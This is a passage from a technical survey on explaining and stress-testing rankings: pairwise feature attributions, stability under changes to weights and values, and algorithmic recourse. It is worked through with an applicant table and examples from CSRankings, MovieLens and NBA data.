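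The shares need their signs beside them, because Eli could not tell from "sat, 40%" alone that his sat mark counts in his favour. Cheng's paper is purely mathematical and includes no test of whether the shares help anyone read a ranking.

### Using the rival as the baseline

Nobody can read margins off LambdaMART's many trees in this way. Pliatsika and colleagues extend ShaRP to pairs by filling each hidden feature with the rival's value instead of values from many other rows. A single baseline item is usually hard to choose because few datasets contain one that is usefully neutral, but in a pairwise comparison the rival serves as the baseline. The method also needs no sampling, because each feature has only one replacement value.

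Dia's contributions to the score relative to Eli are again +0.4, −0.4 and +0.2. To explain the rank instead, the calculation replaces Dia's marks in the table with each mixture of Dia's and Eli's marks. In the ranks below, tied applicants each get the average of their places.

| Marks that stay Dia's own | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.2 | 4 |
| gpa | 4.6 | 2 |
| sat | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| essay | 4.4 | 3 |
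| gpa, sat | 4.2 | 4 |
| gpa, essay | 4.8 | 1 |
| sat, essay | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| all three | 4.4 | 3 |

For these ranks, the Shapley formula gives +2.25 places for gpa, −2.25 for sat and +1 for the essay. Dia and Eli are ranked next to each other, but their differences in gpa and sat each account for more than two places. Dia would rank first if she had Eli's sat score and kept her other marks.

Pliatsika and colleagues demonstrate the method on the computer science departments in CSRankings, where Georgia Tech is fifth and Stanford sixth. Georgia Tech has a lower publication count than Stanford in every area except systems. In their chart, systems raises Georgia Tech by about five places relative to Stanford, and the other areas offset most of that gain.

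A calculation by hand leads to the same conclusion. The CSRankings score is based on a geometric mean of the counts, with 1 added to each, and taking logarithms turns this mean into a weighted sum. The ranking does not change because, as Cheng notes, any transformation that always increases with the score preserves the order. The last column below multiplies each area's weight (its number of sub-areas) by the difference between the two logarithms.

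| Area | Georgia Tech | Stanford | Term in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 28.5 | 36.7 | −1.226 |
| Systems | 7.8 | 5.4 | +3.821 |
| Theory | 6.9 | 13.3 | −1.780 |
| Interdisciplinary | 10.2 | 11.5 | −0.769 |
| Total | | | +0.046 |

Systems gives Georgia Tech a lead of 3.82, and the other three areas together reduce it by 3.78. The remaining 0.04 is so small that rounding in the published counts could account for it. The pairwise explanation is right that systems put Georgia Tech ahead, but a reader should also know that the two departments are practically tied.

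The University of Michigan, in seventh place, also beats Stanford only in systems, where its lead is larger than Georgia Tech's. Pliatsika and colleagues conclude that systems is not important enough to move Michigan past Stanford. In the same hand calculation, systems favours Michigan by 5.36, but Stanford's advantages of 4.16 in interdisciplinary research and about 0.9 and 1.0 in the two remaining areas together outweigh this.

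For scores, the algorithm of Pliatsika and colleagues yields contributions that sum to the full difference between the two items, which is 0.2 for Dia and Eli, as in the table of margins. Baseline Shapley values ordinarily sum to the full difference because the calculation starts from a copy of the rival and ends with the item itself, and this algorithm likewise takes its replacement values from the rival alone. Pliatsika and colleagues write that the contributions sum to half the difference, which would be 0.1 here, because a line in their derivation uses the average of the two items as the starting point.

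Ranks add a complication because a copy of the rival always ties with the rival. If a copy of Stanford replaced Georgia Tech, the two Stanfords would occupy fifth and sixth place. The copy's rank would be 5, 5.5 or 6 depending on the rule for ties, and the contributions would sum to 0, 0.5 or 1 respectively. The contributions can therefore sum to half the difference in rank when two items are neighbours in a list, but this is not a general rule. Anyone who checks an explanation by adding up its contributions needs to know which total to expect.

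### When features interact

The margin no longer has a single exact split between features when the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose the college multiplied gpa by sat instead of adding them. Bob would score 4 × 5 = 20 and Osi 3 × 3 = 9, a margin of 11. If we start from Osi's marks and raise gpa to Bob's level first, gpa adds 3 points and sat then adds 8. If we raise sat first, sat adds 6 and gpa then adds 5. Both splits sum to 11, and the ranker's formula gives no basis for choosing between them.

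Cheng proves that, for smooth scoring functions, this ambiguity disappears only when the score is a sum of one-feature functions. If features interact, the result depends on the path the calculation takes from one item's values to the other's. A Shapley value averages over the possible orders of changing the features, and gives gpa 4 points and sat 7. Cheng suggests moving in a straight line, changing all the features together, and adding up each feature's effect along the way. In this example the straight line also gives 4 and 7, though the two methods can differ for more complicated functions. Both conventions are reasonable, and an explanation should name the one it uses.

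Hu, Chau and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values*, deal with models that directly predict which of two items wins, without scoring either. Such a model can learn preferences that go round in a circle. If one tennis player tends to beat a second, the second tends to beat a third and the third tends to beat the first, no set of scores can reproduce the results. An explanation based on scores would therefore miss part of what the model has learned.

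Hu and colleagues give two reasons not to join the two items into one long row and run ordinary SHAP on such a model. First, doubling the number of features squares the number of subsets, so three marks per applicant would require 64 combinations instead of 8. Second, the same feature would receive two values, one for each item, and the explanation could change with the order of the items.

PrefSHAP hides a feature in both items at once. If it hides the essay grade, the model compares Dia and Eli without using either one's grade. The essay grade receives a single value, and swapping Dia and Eli changes only its sign. PrefSHAP can also assign credit to the circumstances of a comparison, such as the court surface in a tennis match.

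When the model is a difference between two weighted sums, and the replacements for hidden values ignore the item's other marks, PrefSHAP returns the exact margin terms. Hu and colleagues instead draw replacements that fit the values still visible, which can change the result considerably. In the college table, applicants with Dia's gpa and sat have an average essay grade of 3, while those with Eli's have an average of 4.33. With both essays hidden, Eli's expected lead is therefore 0.27. Revealing the essays last is then worth 0.47 to Dia, not 0.2. The 0.47 reflects how far her essay differs from what was expected, while 0.2 is what the formula gives her for it.

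### Points in favour of each candidate

A recruiter who sees only the reasons for the higher-ranked candidate may accept the order too easily. Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluative Item-Contrastive Explanations in Rankings*, want to counter the pull that a high position already exerts on people's judgement. They list what speaks for each of the two candidates, including the one who came lower. Their procedure has four steps:

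1. Find the differences between the two items.
2. Assign each difference to the item it favours.
3. Put the differences in order of importance.
4. Choose which ones to show.

For a linear model, the margin terms provide the first three steps. A term's sign shows which item the feature favours, and its absolute value shows how much the feature matters. The fourth step depends on the reader. Castelnovo and colleagues suggest showing a fixed number of features for each item, or enough features to cover a chosen share of the total difference, including some that favour each item. In the college example, the explanation would show gpa and essay for Dia and sat for Eli.

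They illustrate this with records of 215 MBA students at an Indian college, 148 of whom had found jobs. They trained a logistic regression to predict who would find a job, ranked the students by predicted probability, and compared those in fifth and sixth place.

| Feature | Fifth place | Sixth place | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks at the end of secondary school | 90.9% | 65.5% | Fifth |
| Marks two years earlier | 84.0% | 78.5% | Fifth |
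| Degree marks | 64.5% | 67.0% | Sixth |
| Work experience | No | Yes | Sixth |
| School specialization | Science | Science | Neither |

The recruiter would receive a bar chart of the contributions and a short text. The text says that both candidates are qualified, lists the points in favour of each and reminds the recruiter that the decision is theirs. Castelnovo and colleagues leave numbers and words of praise out of the text, partly because people find statistics hard to use.

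The text gives two points for each candidate, so a recruiter who skips the chart cannot tell why one is ranked above another. The chart shows that the final school marks contribute most to the lead, about twice as much as earlier marks.

The other example ranks credit card customers by how likely they are to leave, so that a bank employee with a limited budget knows whom to contact. The explanation compares the customer in 6th place, who had contacted the bank six times in a year, with the customer in 19th place, who had done so three times but held fewer of the bank's products. The model associates both more contact and fewer products with leaving. The text describes both as characteristics "in favor of" a customer, although they are warning signs. The template was written for job applicants, so its wording needs to change when a high rank is bad news.

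Castelnovo and colleagues demonstrate these explanations on two pairs of items and report no test with recruiters or bank staff. They use only a linear model and leave other rankers for future work. They also exclude pure recommendation, where people see only the top few items.

### Comparing two recommendations

Comparing attributes is of little use to a recommender's user if the ranking depends mainly on their past choices. *Why This, Not That?* (Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues, 2026) explains the ranking with items from the user's history. It identifies films that the user liked and without which the second recommendation would have ranked above the first. Unlike a "because you liked" message, this explains the order of two recommendations. The method changes only the user's history, not the films' attributes.

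In one example, the model ranks *Alien* above *Braveheart* for a made-up user. Removing *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil* from the user's history reverses the order. Other science fiction films in the history, such as *Apollo 13* and *Mission to Mars*, mattered much less, so genre alone would not have predicted this effect.

Trying every subset of a long history would take far too long. Varasteh and colleagues build on LXR, an existing method that trains a neural network to do the searching. The network receives a user's history and one recommended item, and gives every item in the history a number between 0 and 1 for how much it supports the recommendation. To compare two recommendations, the new method, CLXR, combines two such sets of numbers:

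$$m_i=m_i^{\text{target}}\times\bigl(1-m_i^{\text{rival}}\bigr)$$

The target is the higher-ranked recommendation and the rival is the lower-ranked one. If *Alien* is the target and *Braveheart* the rival, a film with 0.9 for *Alien* and 0.2 for *Braveheart* would score 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. A film with 0.9 for both would score only 0.9 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.09, because removing it would weaken both recommendations.

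The most successful version, CLXR-joint, trains the network specifically for comparisons. Training rewards the network when the highlighted films alone produce a wide gap between the target's score and the rival's, and when removing those films lowers the target's score. It also penalises the network for highlighting too much. The recommender stays fixed during training. Once trained, the network can score a new user's history without a new search.

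Varasteh and colleagues tested the method on about 575,000 film ratings from MovieLens, 366,000 music ratings from Yahoo and 487,000 interactions from Pinterest. They used matrix factorization and a variational autoencoder as recommenders. Matrix factorization describes users and items by short lists of numbers and multiplies them together. A variational autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a user's history and reconstructs it with likely additions. For each user, they compared the top recommendation with a random one from places 2 to 10. They removed the highest-scoring tenth of the user's history, then the highest-scoring fifth, and so on until the order of the two recommendations reversed.

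The table gives coverage, the share of users for whom a reversal occurred, followed by the average number of items removed. ACCENT, an older method, estimates how the gap between the two recommendations would change if a past action had been missing from the training data. The last column gives the results of removing the most popular items first.

| Recommender and data | CLXR-joint | LXR | ACCENT | Popularity |
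|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, MovieLens | 80%, 24 | 72%, 33 | 68%, 28 | 56%, 50 |
| Matrix factorization, Yahoo | 81%, 7 | 78%, 11 | 79%, 11 | 66%, 15 |
| Matrix factorization, Pinterest | 77%, 9 | 74%, 11 | 58%, 14 | 62%, 16 |
| Autoencoder, MovieLens | 92%, 21 | 82%, 30 | 77%, 34 | 74%, 64 |
| Autoencoder, Yahoo | 83%, 9 | 73%, 14 | 67%, 12 | 65%, 20 |
| Autoencoder, Pinterest | 78%, 12 | 74%, 15 | 86%, 9 | 72%, 15 |

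CLXR-joint did best on both measures in five of the six settings. ACCENT did best with the autoencoder on Pinterest. The best MovieLens result covers 92% of users but requires removing 21 films on average, more than a fifth of a typical history. A list of 21 films is too long for a short answer to a simple question. Varasteh and colleagues suggest summarising such lists, for example as "25 Marvel action films", but have not built this.

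The averages leave out users for whom no reversal occurred, so a method can look concise by failing on the difficult cases. On the Yahoo data with matrix factorization, an untrained combination of two LXR explanations removed 10 items on average, one fewer than LXR alone, but it reversed the ranking for only 63% of users instead of 78%. The test also removes items in steps of a tenth of the history and only in the order that the explainer proposes, so it may miss a smaller set that would reverse the ranking.

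A user may also find it hard to imagine never having liked popular items such as *Star Wars* or *Titanic*, even if removing them does reverse the order of two recommendations. Varasteh and colleagues trained a version that ignores the most popular 15% of items. On MovieLens, coverage fell from 93% to 81% with the autoencoder and from 81% to 56% with matrix factorization. On Yahoo, it fell from 81% to 26% and from 87% to 24%, respectively. (The starting figures differ slightly from those in the main results.) The remaining sets took up roughly the same share of the history as before. Many of the successful reversals, especially for music, had therefore relied on very popular items.

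Some reversals may be impossible whatever the user's history. Varasteh and colleagues give the example of *Barbie* and *A Taste of Cherry*, an Iranian film that won the top prize at Cannes. A recommender trained on a general American audience might put *Barbie* first for any realistic user. The accurate explanation is then that *Barbie* is far more popular, and listing the user's past choices would add nothing to it. Varasteh and colleagues have not yet tested any of these explanations on people, but they plan to study whether users find them understandable and useful.

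### Labelled features in a generative recommender

Generative recommenders produce a short code for the next item, one symbol at a time, much as a language model produces words. The symbols usually mean nothing to a reader. *The Vocabulary Is Already Here* (Luo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) takes its symbols from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. Many of these features have plain-language descriptions, such as "red". Each item's code lists its most distinctive features and their relative strengths.

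This makes it possible to split a margin even though the recommender is a large neural network. An item's score has one part for how probable the model considers each feature in its code, and another for how well the item's feature strengths match the predicted ones. Both parts are sums over the features. Subtracting one item's sum from the other's gives

$$s(a)-s(b)=\sum_j\bigl(\phi_a(j)-\phi_b(j)\bigr)$$

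where φₐ(j) is what feature j contributes to item a's score, with zero for any feature that is not in the item's code. In an example with toys, a box of LEGO bricks beats a set of Bruder construction accessories by 0.2897. The probabilities of the features contribute +0.2993 and the match in strengths −0.0096. The comparison between the first feature in each code, one of them related to LEGO, favours the bricks, while the second position favours the accessories.

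The arithmetic is exact, but the terms for individual features can mislead. The probability part of each term is a logarithm that is never above zero. A feature that only one of the items has can therefore count against that item merely because the model was less than certain of it, unless the match in strengths makes up for this. In the example, Luo and colleagues group the terms by position, which reduces the problem by comparing one feature with another. The labels describe the text of the product listings. They show which properties the recommender predicted, but not which of the user's earlier purchases led to the prediction.

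### From pairs to the whole list

A list of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The eight applicants form 28 pairs, and the 189 departments in CSRankings form 17,766, which is too many for anyone to read a separate explanation for each.

When the score is a weighted sum, there is no need to compare every pair of items separately, because the terms for neighbouring items add up to the terms for items further apart. For example, Dia's lead over Eli (+0.4, −0.4, +0.2) plus Eli's lead over Fay (−0.4, +0.4, 0) gives Dia's lead over Fay (0, 0, +0.2). With eight items, the seven comparisons between neighbours are therefore enough to work out all 28 pairwise comparisons.

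This shortcut fails when attributes interact. Suppose again that the score is gpa times sat, and that each comparison averages the two orders. Dia and Bob both score 20, and Osi scores 9.

| Comparison | gpa | sat | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dia over Osi | +7 | +4 | 11 |
| Bob over Osi | +4 | +7 | 11 |
| Dia over Bob, from the two rows above | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| Dia over Bob, compared directly | +4.5 | −4.5 | 0 |

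The credit for each feature is inconsistent across the comparisons, even though the margins agree. Cheng measures this inconsistency by adding up a feature's terms around a triangle of three items. In a weighted sum, the total for each feature is always zero. Here, going from Bob to Dia to Osi and back to Bob, it is −1.5 for gpa and +1.5 for sat. These totals cancel because the scores themselves are consistent. An applicant who compares herself with two rivals could thus receive two correct explanations that are inconsistent with each other, and pairwise explanations from a ranker like LambdaMART may not combine into one account of the list.

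## What would have to change for an item to move?

Kat now knows from the two explanations that her essay lowered her rank and which marks put each rival above her, but not what it would take to get an interview. Sensitivity analysis addresses such questions by changing an input and recording how the ranks change. The question it answers depends on which input the analyst changes.

| What changes | What the analyst computes | Question answered | Kat's case |
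|---|---|---|---|
| The item's own values | The new rank, or the smallest change that reaches a target rank | What would this item need in order to move? | One more sat point puts her fourth |
| The ranker's weights | The range of weights that gives the same order | Would another reasonable formula give another ranking? | With the essay still at 0.2, gpa would need a weight above 0.7 |
| The other items, or the links between them | The new order after removing or altering them | How much does this place depend on the competition? | She gets an interview if any two of the five applicants above her withdraw |

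### The cheapest way up

For a weighted sum, we can find the required change directly. Let T be the score that the item has to beat. If only feature j changes, it must rise by more than

$$\frac{T-f(x)}{w_j}$$

Kat has 4.0 points and Eli, in fourth place, has 4.2. To overtake Eli, she needs to gain more than half a point in sat or more than one point in essay. In whole grades, that means one sat point or two essay points, and either would take her to 4.4 and fourth place. Her gpa can't rise because it is already at the top mark.

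She could move up with a smaller increase in sat than in the essay, even though the essay was her main weakness in the attributions for her rank. An attribution depends partly on how far a mark is from the average, and her essay mark is much further below average than her sat mark. But the effect of one more grade on her score depends only on the attribute's weight, and sat has twice the weight of the essay.

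Kat can gain at most one sat point, which would take her to fourth, but three more essay points would take her to third. Comparing the changes by points also assumes that a point takes the same effort in either mark. If raising her sat by one point takes more work than raising her essay by two, she should work on the essay. Neither the ranker nor the table contains information about effort, so someone has to supply it.

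The score from a sum of trees like LambdaMART stays flat over a range of an attribute's values and then jumps. Because the effect per point isn't constant, an analyst has to search for the required change by querying the ranker.

### How far can a small change move an item?

The artificial data of Pliatsika and colleagues contradicted the assumption that items stay near their present rank. Their table with one bell-curve feature and one yes-or-no feature suggests how this can happen. The item just below the middle has the best bell-curve value of all the items with a 0 for the yes-or-no feature. If its 0 became a 1, it would pass almost every item above it. The example refutes the assumption, but it does not show that small changes usually have large effects, because going from 0 to 1 is the largest change a yes-or-no feature allows.

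Campbell and Moskovitch (2026), in *Local Stability of Rankings*, measure the effect of small changes for one item at a time. The user states how far each value could reasonably vary, which defines a box B of possible changes, and how many places k the item may move before the move counts as significant. A change belongs to the stable zone Z if neither it nor any change of equal or smaller size in every feature moves the item more than k places. Local stability is the share of the box that the stable zone fills:

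$$\text{local stability}=\frac{\mathrm{Vol}(B\cap Z)}{\mathrm{Vol}(B)}$$

Suppose each of Kat's marks could be off by up to half a grade. She stays sixth as long as her score rises or falls by no more than 0.2. By this definition, her sixth place has a local stability of 0.29.

Computing the measure exactly is intractable in general, so Campbell and Moskovitch estimate it by sampling. Their algorithm draws random changes from the box, keeps the smallest ones that move the item too far, and uses them to mark the edge of the stable zone. It then draws new changes from inside the zone to check how many of them also move the item too far. The method needs only the ranker's output, so it works for learned rankers too.

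Campbell and Moskovitch tested the method on a boosted-tree model trained to reproduce a sports website's ranking of 100 NBA players from five season totals, such as points and rebounds. Each total could vary by about 5% of the largest difference between players. Nikola Jokić ranked first, but with a local stability of only 0.02. He scored 2,085 points that season, and ten more points, three fewer rebounds and about one fewer assist, steal and block would have put him second. Most of the top ten were stable to within three places. Joel Embiid was the exception, since very small changes dropped him out of the top ten. He had played only 39 games because of injuries, so his totals resembled those of lower-ranked players. They conclude that the model had overfitted to him.

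The computer science departments in CSRankings were steadier. No reasonable change moved the top two departments, or moved any other department in the top ten by more than five places. But Georgia Tech would fall from fifth to eighth if its count of systems publications, adjusted for shared authorship, dropped by one.

In CSRankings, a small change to one area could be enough to move a department. But the basketball model had learned interactions between the statistics, and several of them typically had to change together before a player moved. An analyst who varied one statistic at a time would have judged the basketball ranking much more stable than it was.

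Testing one attribute at a time can fail even for a weighted sum, because ranks move in steps. If Kat gained half a sat point alone or one essay point alone, she would tie with Eli and Fay at 4.2 and stay sixth under the row rule. With both gains, she would score 4.4 and rank fourth.

### Changing the weights

An analyst can try new weights by dragging column headers in LineUp, the bar-chart tool of Gratzl and colleagues. In a qualitative study, users quickly solved complex ranking tasks with it. For the college, widening the gpa column even slightly at the expense of sat would lift Fay above Eli and give her the interview. But each drag tests only one set of weights, so an analyst may miss an important change between two settings.

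*WeightLifter* (Pajer, Streit and colleagues, 2016) displays regions of weights instead of single points. It handles up to ten criteria, shows how sensitive a decision is to the weights, and helps users find the regions in which a given option does well. Pajer and colleagues describe its use in automotive engineering and report favourable comments from users, though these are weaker evidence than a timed comparison with another tool.

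An analyst trying small adjustments near the college's formula would never see Kat enter the top four, but a view of regions shows which weights would put her there. Dia and Fay match her gpa and sat and have better essays, so no set of positive weights can put her above them. To reach the top four, she must pass both Bob and Cal, who have identical marks. That requires the gpa weight to exceed the sat weight plus three times the essay weight.

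### The stability of a ranking

*On Obtaining Stable Rankings* (Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues, 2018) measures the size of such a region as the ranking's stability, which is the share of all possible weightings that produce exactly that ranking. The user can restrict the calculation to weightings that seem acceptable, such as those in which aptitude counts about twice as much as experience.

With two features, only the ratio of the weights affects the order. Each ratio corresponds to an angle θ between 0° and 90°, where tan θ = w₂/w₁. Two items a and b tie at the angle

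$$\theta_{ab}=\arctan\frac{b_1-a_1}{a_2-b_2}$$

If a ranks directly above b and is better on feature 1 but worse on feature 2, their order holds only below this angle. If a is better on feature 2 but worse on feature 1, the order holds only above it. If a is at least as good on both and better on one, the pair sets no limit. The calculation goes down the list once, comparing each item with the next, and keeps the highest lower limit θₗ and the lowest upper limit θᵤ. The stability is then (θᵤ − θₗ)/90°. (A sentence in the paper reverses the two cases, but the published algorithm has them right.)

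Asudeh and colleagues give the example of five job candidates scored on aptitude and experience. With equal weights, their order is A (0.83, 0.65), B (0.70, 0.68), C (0.58, 0.78), D (0.53, 0.82) and E (0.63, 0.71).

| Neighbours | Weight ratio at which they tie | Order holds |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 4.33 | below 77.0° |
| B over C | 1.20 | below 50.2° |
| C over D | 1.25 | below 51.3° |
| D over E | 0.91 | above 42.3° |

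The ranking stays the same from 42.3° to 50.2°, which means experience can count between 0.91 and 1.2 times as much as aptitude without changing the order. This range covers 7.9° of the possible 90°, so the ranking's stability is 8.8%. That is about average for these candidates, whose eleven possible rankings have a mean stability of 9.1%.

With more features, each pair of neighbours sets a flat boundary through the space of weights, and together the boundaries enclose a cone. Computing the cone's exact volume is intractable when there are many features, so Asudeh and colleagues estimate it by drawing random weights.

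Their main illustration is CSMetrics, which ranks computer science institutions by a mixture of measured and predicted citations. Varying the mixture produces 336 different rankings of the top 100 departments. The ranking that gives measured citations a weight parameter of 0.3 puts Cornell 11th and has a stability of 0.3%. The most stable ranking puts Cornell 10th and has a stability of 2%, but it requires a parameter of 0.608.

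A stability of 0.3% is average when 336 rankings are possible. Any long list of closely matched items has many possible orders, so most of them will have low stability. Asudeh and colleagues suggest that consumers could read a low value as evidence that someone picked the weights to get a particular result, but a low value alone doesn't show this.

The college table has the same problem on a small scale. Suppose the essay keeps its weight of 0.2 and the college divides the remaining 0.8 between gpa and sat. The published order holds only if sat gets between 0.4 and 0.5, an eighth of the possible range. The same four people get interviews for any sat weight from 0.4 to 0.8, half of the range. The college's actual sat weight is 0.4, at the lower end of both ranges. With 0.41 for gpa and 0.39 for sat, Fay would get an interview instead of Eli.

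Chen and Jagadish (2026), in *The General Stability of Ranking*, therefore give partial credit for similar rankings:

$$\text{general stability}(r_0)=\sum_r p(r)\,e^{-d(r_0,r)}$$

Here p(r) is the share of acceptable weightings that produce ranking r, and d is its distance from the ranking r₀ under study. An identical ranking has distance 0, so its full share counts. The user chooses the distance measure, so a swap at the top can count for more than one at the bottom. In one of the paper's examples, two rankings each occupy 20% of the weight space, but the first has a general stability of 0.42 because it has close neighbours, while the second has only distant ones and scores 0.21. If the distance is zero when the top k items stay the same and infinite otherwise, the formula gives the share of weightings that preserve the top k.

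Chen and Jagadish note that a stable ranking is not necessarily the most appropriate one. Stability under new weights also does not imply stability under new attribute values. Campbell and Moskovitch constructed a list in which each item beats the next by 1 in every attribute. No choice of weights can change its order, but the local stability of its items was at most 0.08 unless k covered the whole list. In another artificial dataset, the ranking had a weight stability of only 0.03, but the items' average local stability was 0.45 when small moves among nearly equal items were ignored.

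Ranking Facts, the label designed by Yang and colleagues, includes a simpler measure of stability. It fits a straight line to the scores in rank order, and in one example it treats a ranking as unstable if the slope is 0.25 or less. The slope for the eight applicants is about 0.2. If the college marked out of 50 instead of 5, the slope would be ten times as steep but the order would be the same, so a fixed threshold makes sense only for scores on a known scale.

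### Changing the competition

The effect of removing an item is hard to predict when scores depend on other items, as they do in network rankings. Xie and colleagues' tool therefore tests the removal of every node and gives each one a sensitivity index. Analysts pick a node from a list ordered by this index and examine which others rose or fell when it was removed. They can then add constraints based on what they find, and the tool updates the list.

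This approach works with any algorithm that ranks nodes in a graph, but it requires rerunning the algorithm for each node. It also tests only single removals, so it can miss the large effect of removing two blogs that link to the same sites. Removing either one alone may have little effect because the other still supports those sites. In a recommender system, the analyst can also change the user's history, as Varasteh and colleagues do to reverse the order of two films.

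A college may also want to know whether its formula would behave the same way with next year's applicants. *A Human-in-the-loop Workflow for Multi-Factorial Sensitivity Analysis of Algorithmic Rankers* (Yuan and Dasgupta, 2023) addresses this with simulated data. The user specifies how each attribute is distributed and how strongly the attributes correlate, and the program generates matching items. They can then vary the distributions, the ranker's parameters and the range of ranks under study, and compare the resulting attributions on screen. Changing several factors together can show, for example, that a weight matters near the top only when two attributes are strongly correlated. The workflow covers rankers that use a weighted sum, and its conclusions apply to a real pool only if the simulated one resembles it.

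### Advice when rivals also improve

Algorithmic recourse is advice to a rejected person on the least costly change that would get them accepted. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) defines it for cases where only the top k succeed. The threshold s is the k-th highest score, and the advice is the set of new values x′ that solves

$$\min_{x'} c(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\ge s$$

where c is the cost of changing x into x′. For Kat, s is 4.2. One more essay point would meet the condition exactly, but under the row rule she would still be sixth. A recourse method for rankings has to aim above the threshold unless ties go in the person's favour.

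Other people also improve, which is a larger problem. Suppose Kat gains her sat point while Fay gains one essay point. Kat, Fay and Dia then all have 4.4, and the row rule puts Kat fifth. Kat and Fay each followed advice that would have worked if the other had done nothing.

Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues simulated this problem over many rounds of applications in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025). In each round, new candidates arrive, a fixed number are accepted and leave the pool, and the rest receive advice on what to change. Some give up, some fail to make the changes, and some wait before applying again. When the advice aimed at the latest acceptance threshold, only about 40% of those who carried it out and reapplied were accepted.

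Ceccon and colleagues trained two programs by trial and error in the simulation. One sets a target score based on how the applicant pool is likely to change. The other finds changes that reach the target, favouring features that are easier for candidates to improve. With this method, up to about 95% of candidates who followed the advice succeeded. But the targets were higher, so fewer candidates reached them. The trade-off was sharper when improvement was difficult, or when the advice had to stay valid for five rounds instead of one.

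*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) studies a single round in which the people accepted earlier continue to compete. In that round, aiming for the old threshold takes effort but barely improves anyone's chances over doing nothing, because the people accepted earlier already fill every place and a newcomer who only just reaches the old threshold ranks behind nearly all of them.

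Jabbari's algorithm chooses advice for all the rejected applicants together. It repeats three steps:

1. It sets a target score for each person and estimates who should receive advice at all.
2. It works out everyone's new scores and finds the threshold that again fills exactly the available places.
3. It adjusts the targets and the choice of recipients to lower the total cost and raise the number accepted, allowing for the effect of the advice on the threshold.

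Jabbari tested it on four public datasets about income and credit and on two artificial ones. By default, 40% of people were accepted, and each person could change their standardized features by a total distance of at most 0.75. Personal targets gave the highest acceptance rates among people initially rejected, but a single target for everyone often had a lower average cost. On Californian income data, raising the limit on changes from 0.25 to 1.5 raised the acceptance rate under personal targets from 9.6% to 51.4% and the average cost from 0.05 to 1.11. At the higher limit, a single target achieved about the same acceptance rate at an average cost of 0.61.

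The number of places is fixed, so these acceptance rates describe who gets them, and every rejected applicant who gets in displaces someone else. If there are places for 40% of applicants, even perfect advice could get at most two thirds of the rejected applicants in, and only by displacing everyone accepted the first time. Advising the whole pool can therefore make people put in effort without increasing the number who succeed. In one artificial dataset, withholding advice from some applicants cut the average effort from 0.223 to 0.148 and lowered the acceptance rate only from 14.4% to 13.9%.

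Choosing whom to advise raises a fairness problem. On the Adult income dataset, the algorithm advised about 84% of eligible men and 67% of eligible women, and men's acceptance rate rose about twice as much (23 percentage points versus 11). The algorithm was not constrained to treat the groups equally. An older method, *RAGUEL* (2022), re-ranks items under group fairness constraints while keeping the suggested changes as small as possible.

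Neither Ceccon and colleagues nor Jabbari observed real people following advice. Ceccon and colleagues also generated features independently, and Jabbari measured effort as straight-line distance, treating categories as if people could change them by fractions. Real attributes often change together. The route that takes Kat the least effort ends with a 5 in both gpa and sat, a combination none of the eight applicants has. If she has to split the same study hours between both, her gpa may fall while her sat rises, and losing one gpa point would cancel the whole gain. A method that models how one attribute affects another could account for this, but it would need causal knowledge that a table of marks does not contain.

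### Improving or gaming

Advice on how to rise in a ranking can also help people raise their scores without becoming better candidates. Kat might gain her sat point by learning more mathematics or by learning tricks for multiple-choice tests, and her score rises equally either way. Jabbari assumes that the relationship between people's features and their true qualifications stays the same after they follow the advice, but test coaching changes that relationship. Institutions also respond to ranking formulas. Asudeh and colleagues cite evidence that university rankings significantly affect universities' policies.

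The people who design a ranking can also manipulate it. A college that preferred Fay to Eli would need to move only a hundredth of the total weight from sat to gpa, and both formulas would look reasonable. Publishing the range of weights that preserves the interview list would expose this, but it would also show applicants which marks are worth working on.

A college could detect gaming if it later learned which applicants were actually good. *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments* (2026) points out that this information is usually unavailable in admissions, hiring and promotion, where the designer's scoring rule takes its place. Without it, the college would see only that Kat's score had risen to 4.4.

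## How can one tell whether an explanation is true to the ranker?

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the ranker computes, whether or not it sounds convincing. Anyone can check an attribution for the college's formula by hand, but a LambdaMART score comes from hundreds of trees, and methods for explaining it often give different results.

*Local Point-wise Explanations of LambdaMART* reports a case in which three explanation methods disagreed about whether a feature helped a web document that a ranker had placed third for its query. The feature was how often the query words occur in the whole text. LIME gave it +0.032, SHAP −0.016 and LIRME −0.062. The paper also compares how each pair of methods ordered features by importance, ignoring the signs, on three web-search datasets. Kendall's τ was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, so two methods typically disagreed about the order of a fifth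 to a third of all feature pairs.

### Why there is no answer key

Even complete knowledge of a ranker doesn't always determine the true contributions, so we can't always settle such a disagreement by looking them up. Suppose the college replaced its formula with a small decision tree. Anyone with an essay grade of at least 4 gets a score of 1. Of the rest, those with a sat of 5 also get 1, and everyone else gets 0. Bob, Cal, Dia and Eli score 1, so the average score is 0.5.

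Dia's essay grade is 4, so the tree never uses her sat mark. A method that follows her path through the tree gives the essay +0.5 and sat 0. The Shapley calculation, taking all hidden values from the same row, gives the essay +0.56 and sat −0.06. Sat gets a negative value because the calculation includes the case where her essay grade is hidden, and in that case her sat mark of 4 would count slightly against her.

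Both answers add up to 0.5 and neither contains a mistake, but they define "contribution" differently. A test that treats one of them as the truth will give a low score to a perfect calculation of the other, and several published tests do this.

### Rankers with readable parts

*Evaluating Local Model-Agnostic Explanations of Learning to Rank Models with Decision Paths* takes its reference values from the path that a document follows through a tree. In one version, a feature's importance is the change in the predicted value at each split that uses it. For example, one document starts at the root value of 0.375. The first split raises the prediction to 0.606, so the feature used there gets +0.231. The next split lowers it to 0.532, so the feature used there gets −0.074. The other version counts how often each feature appears on the path. This document's path uses four features once each, so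 each gets 0.25.

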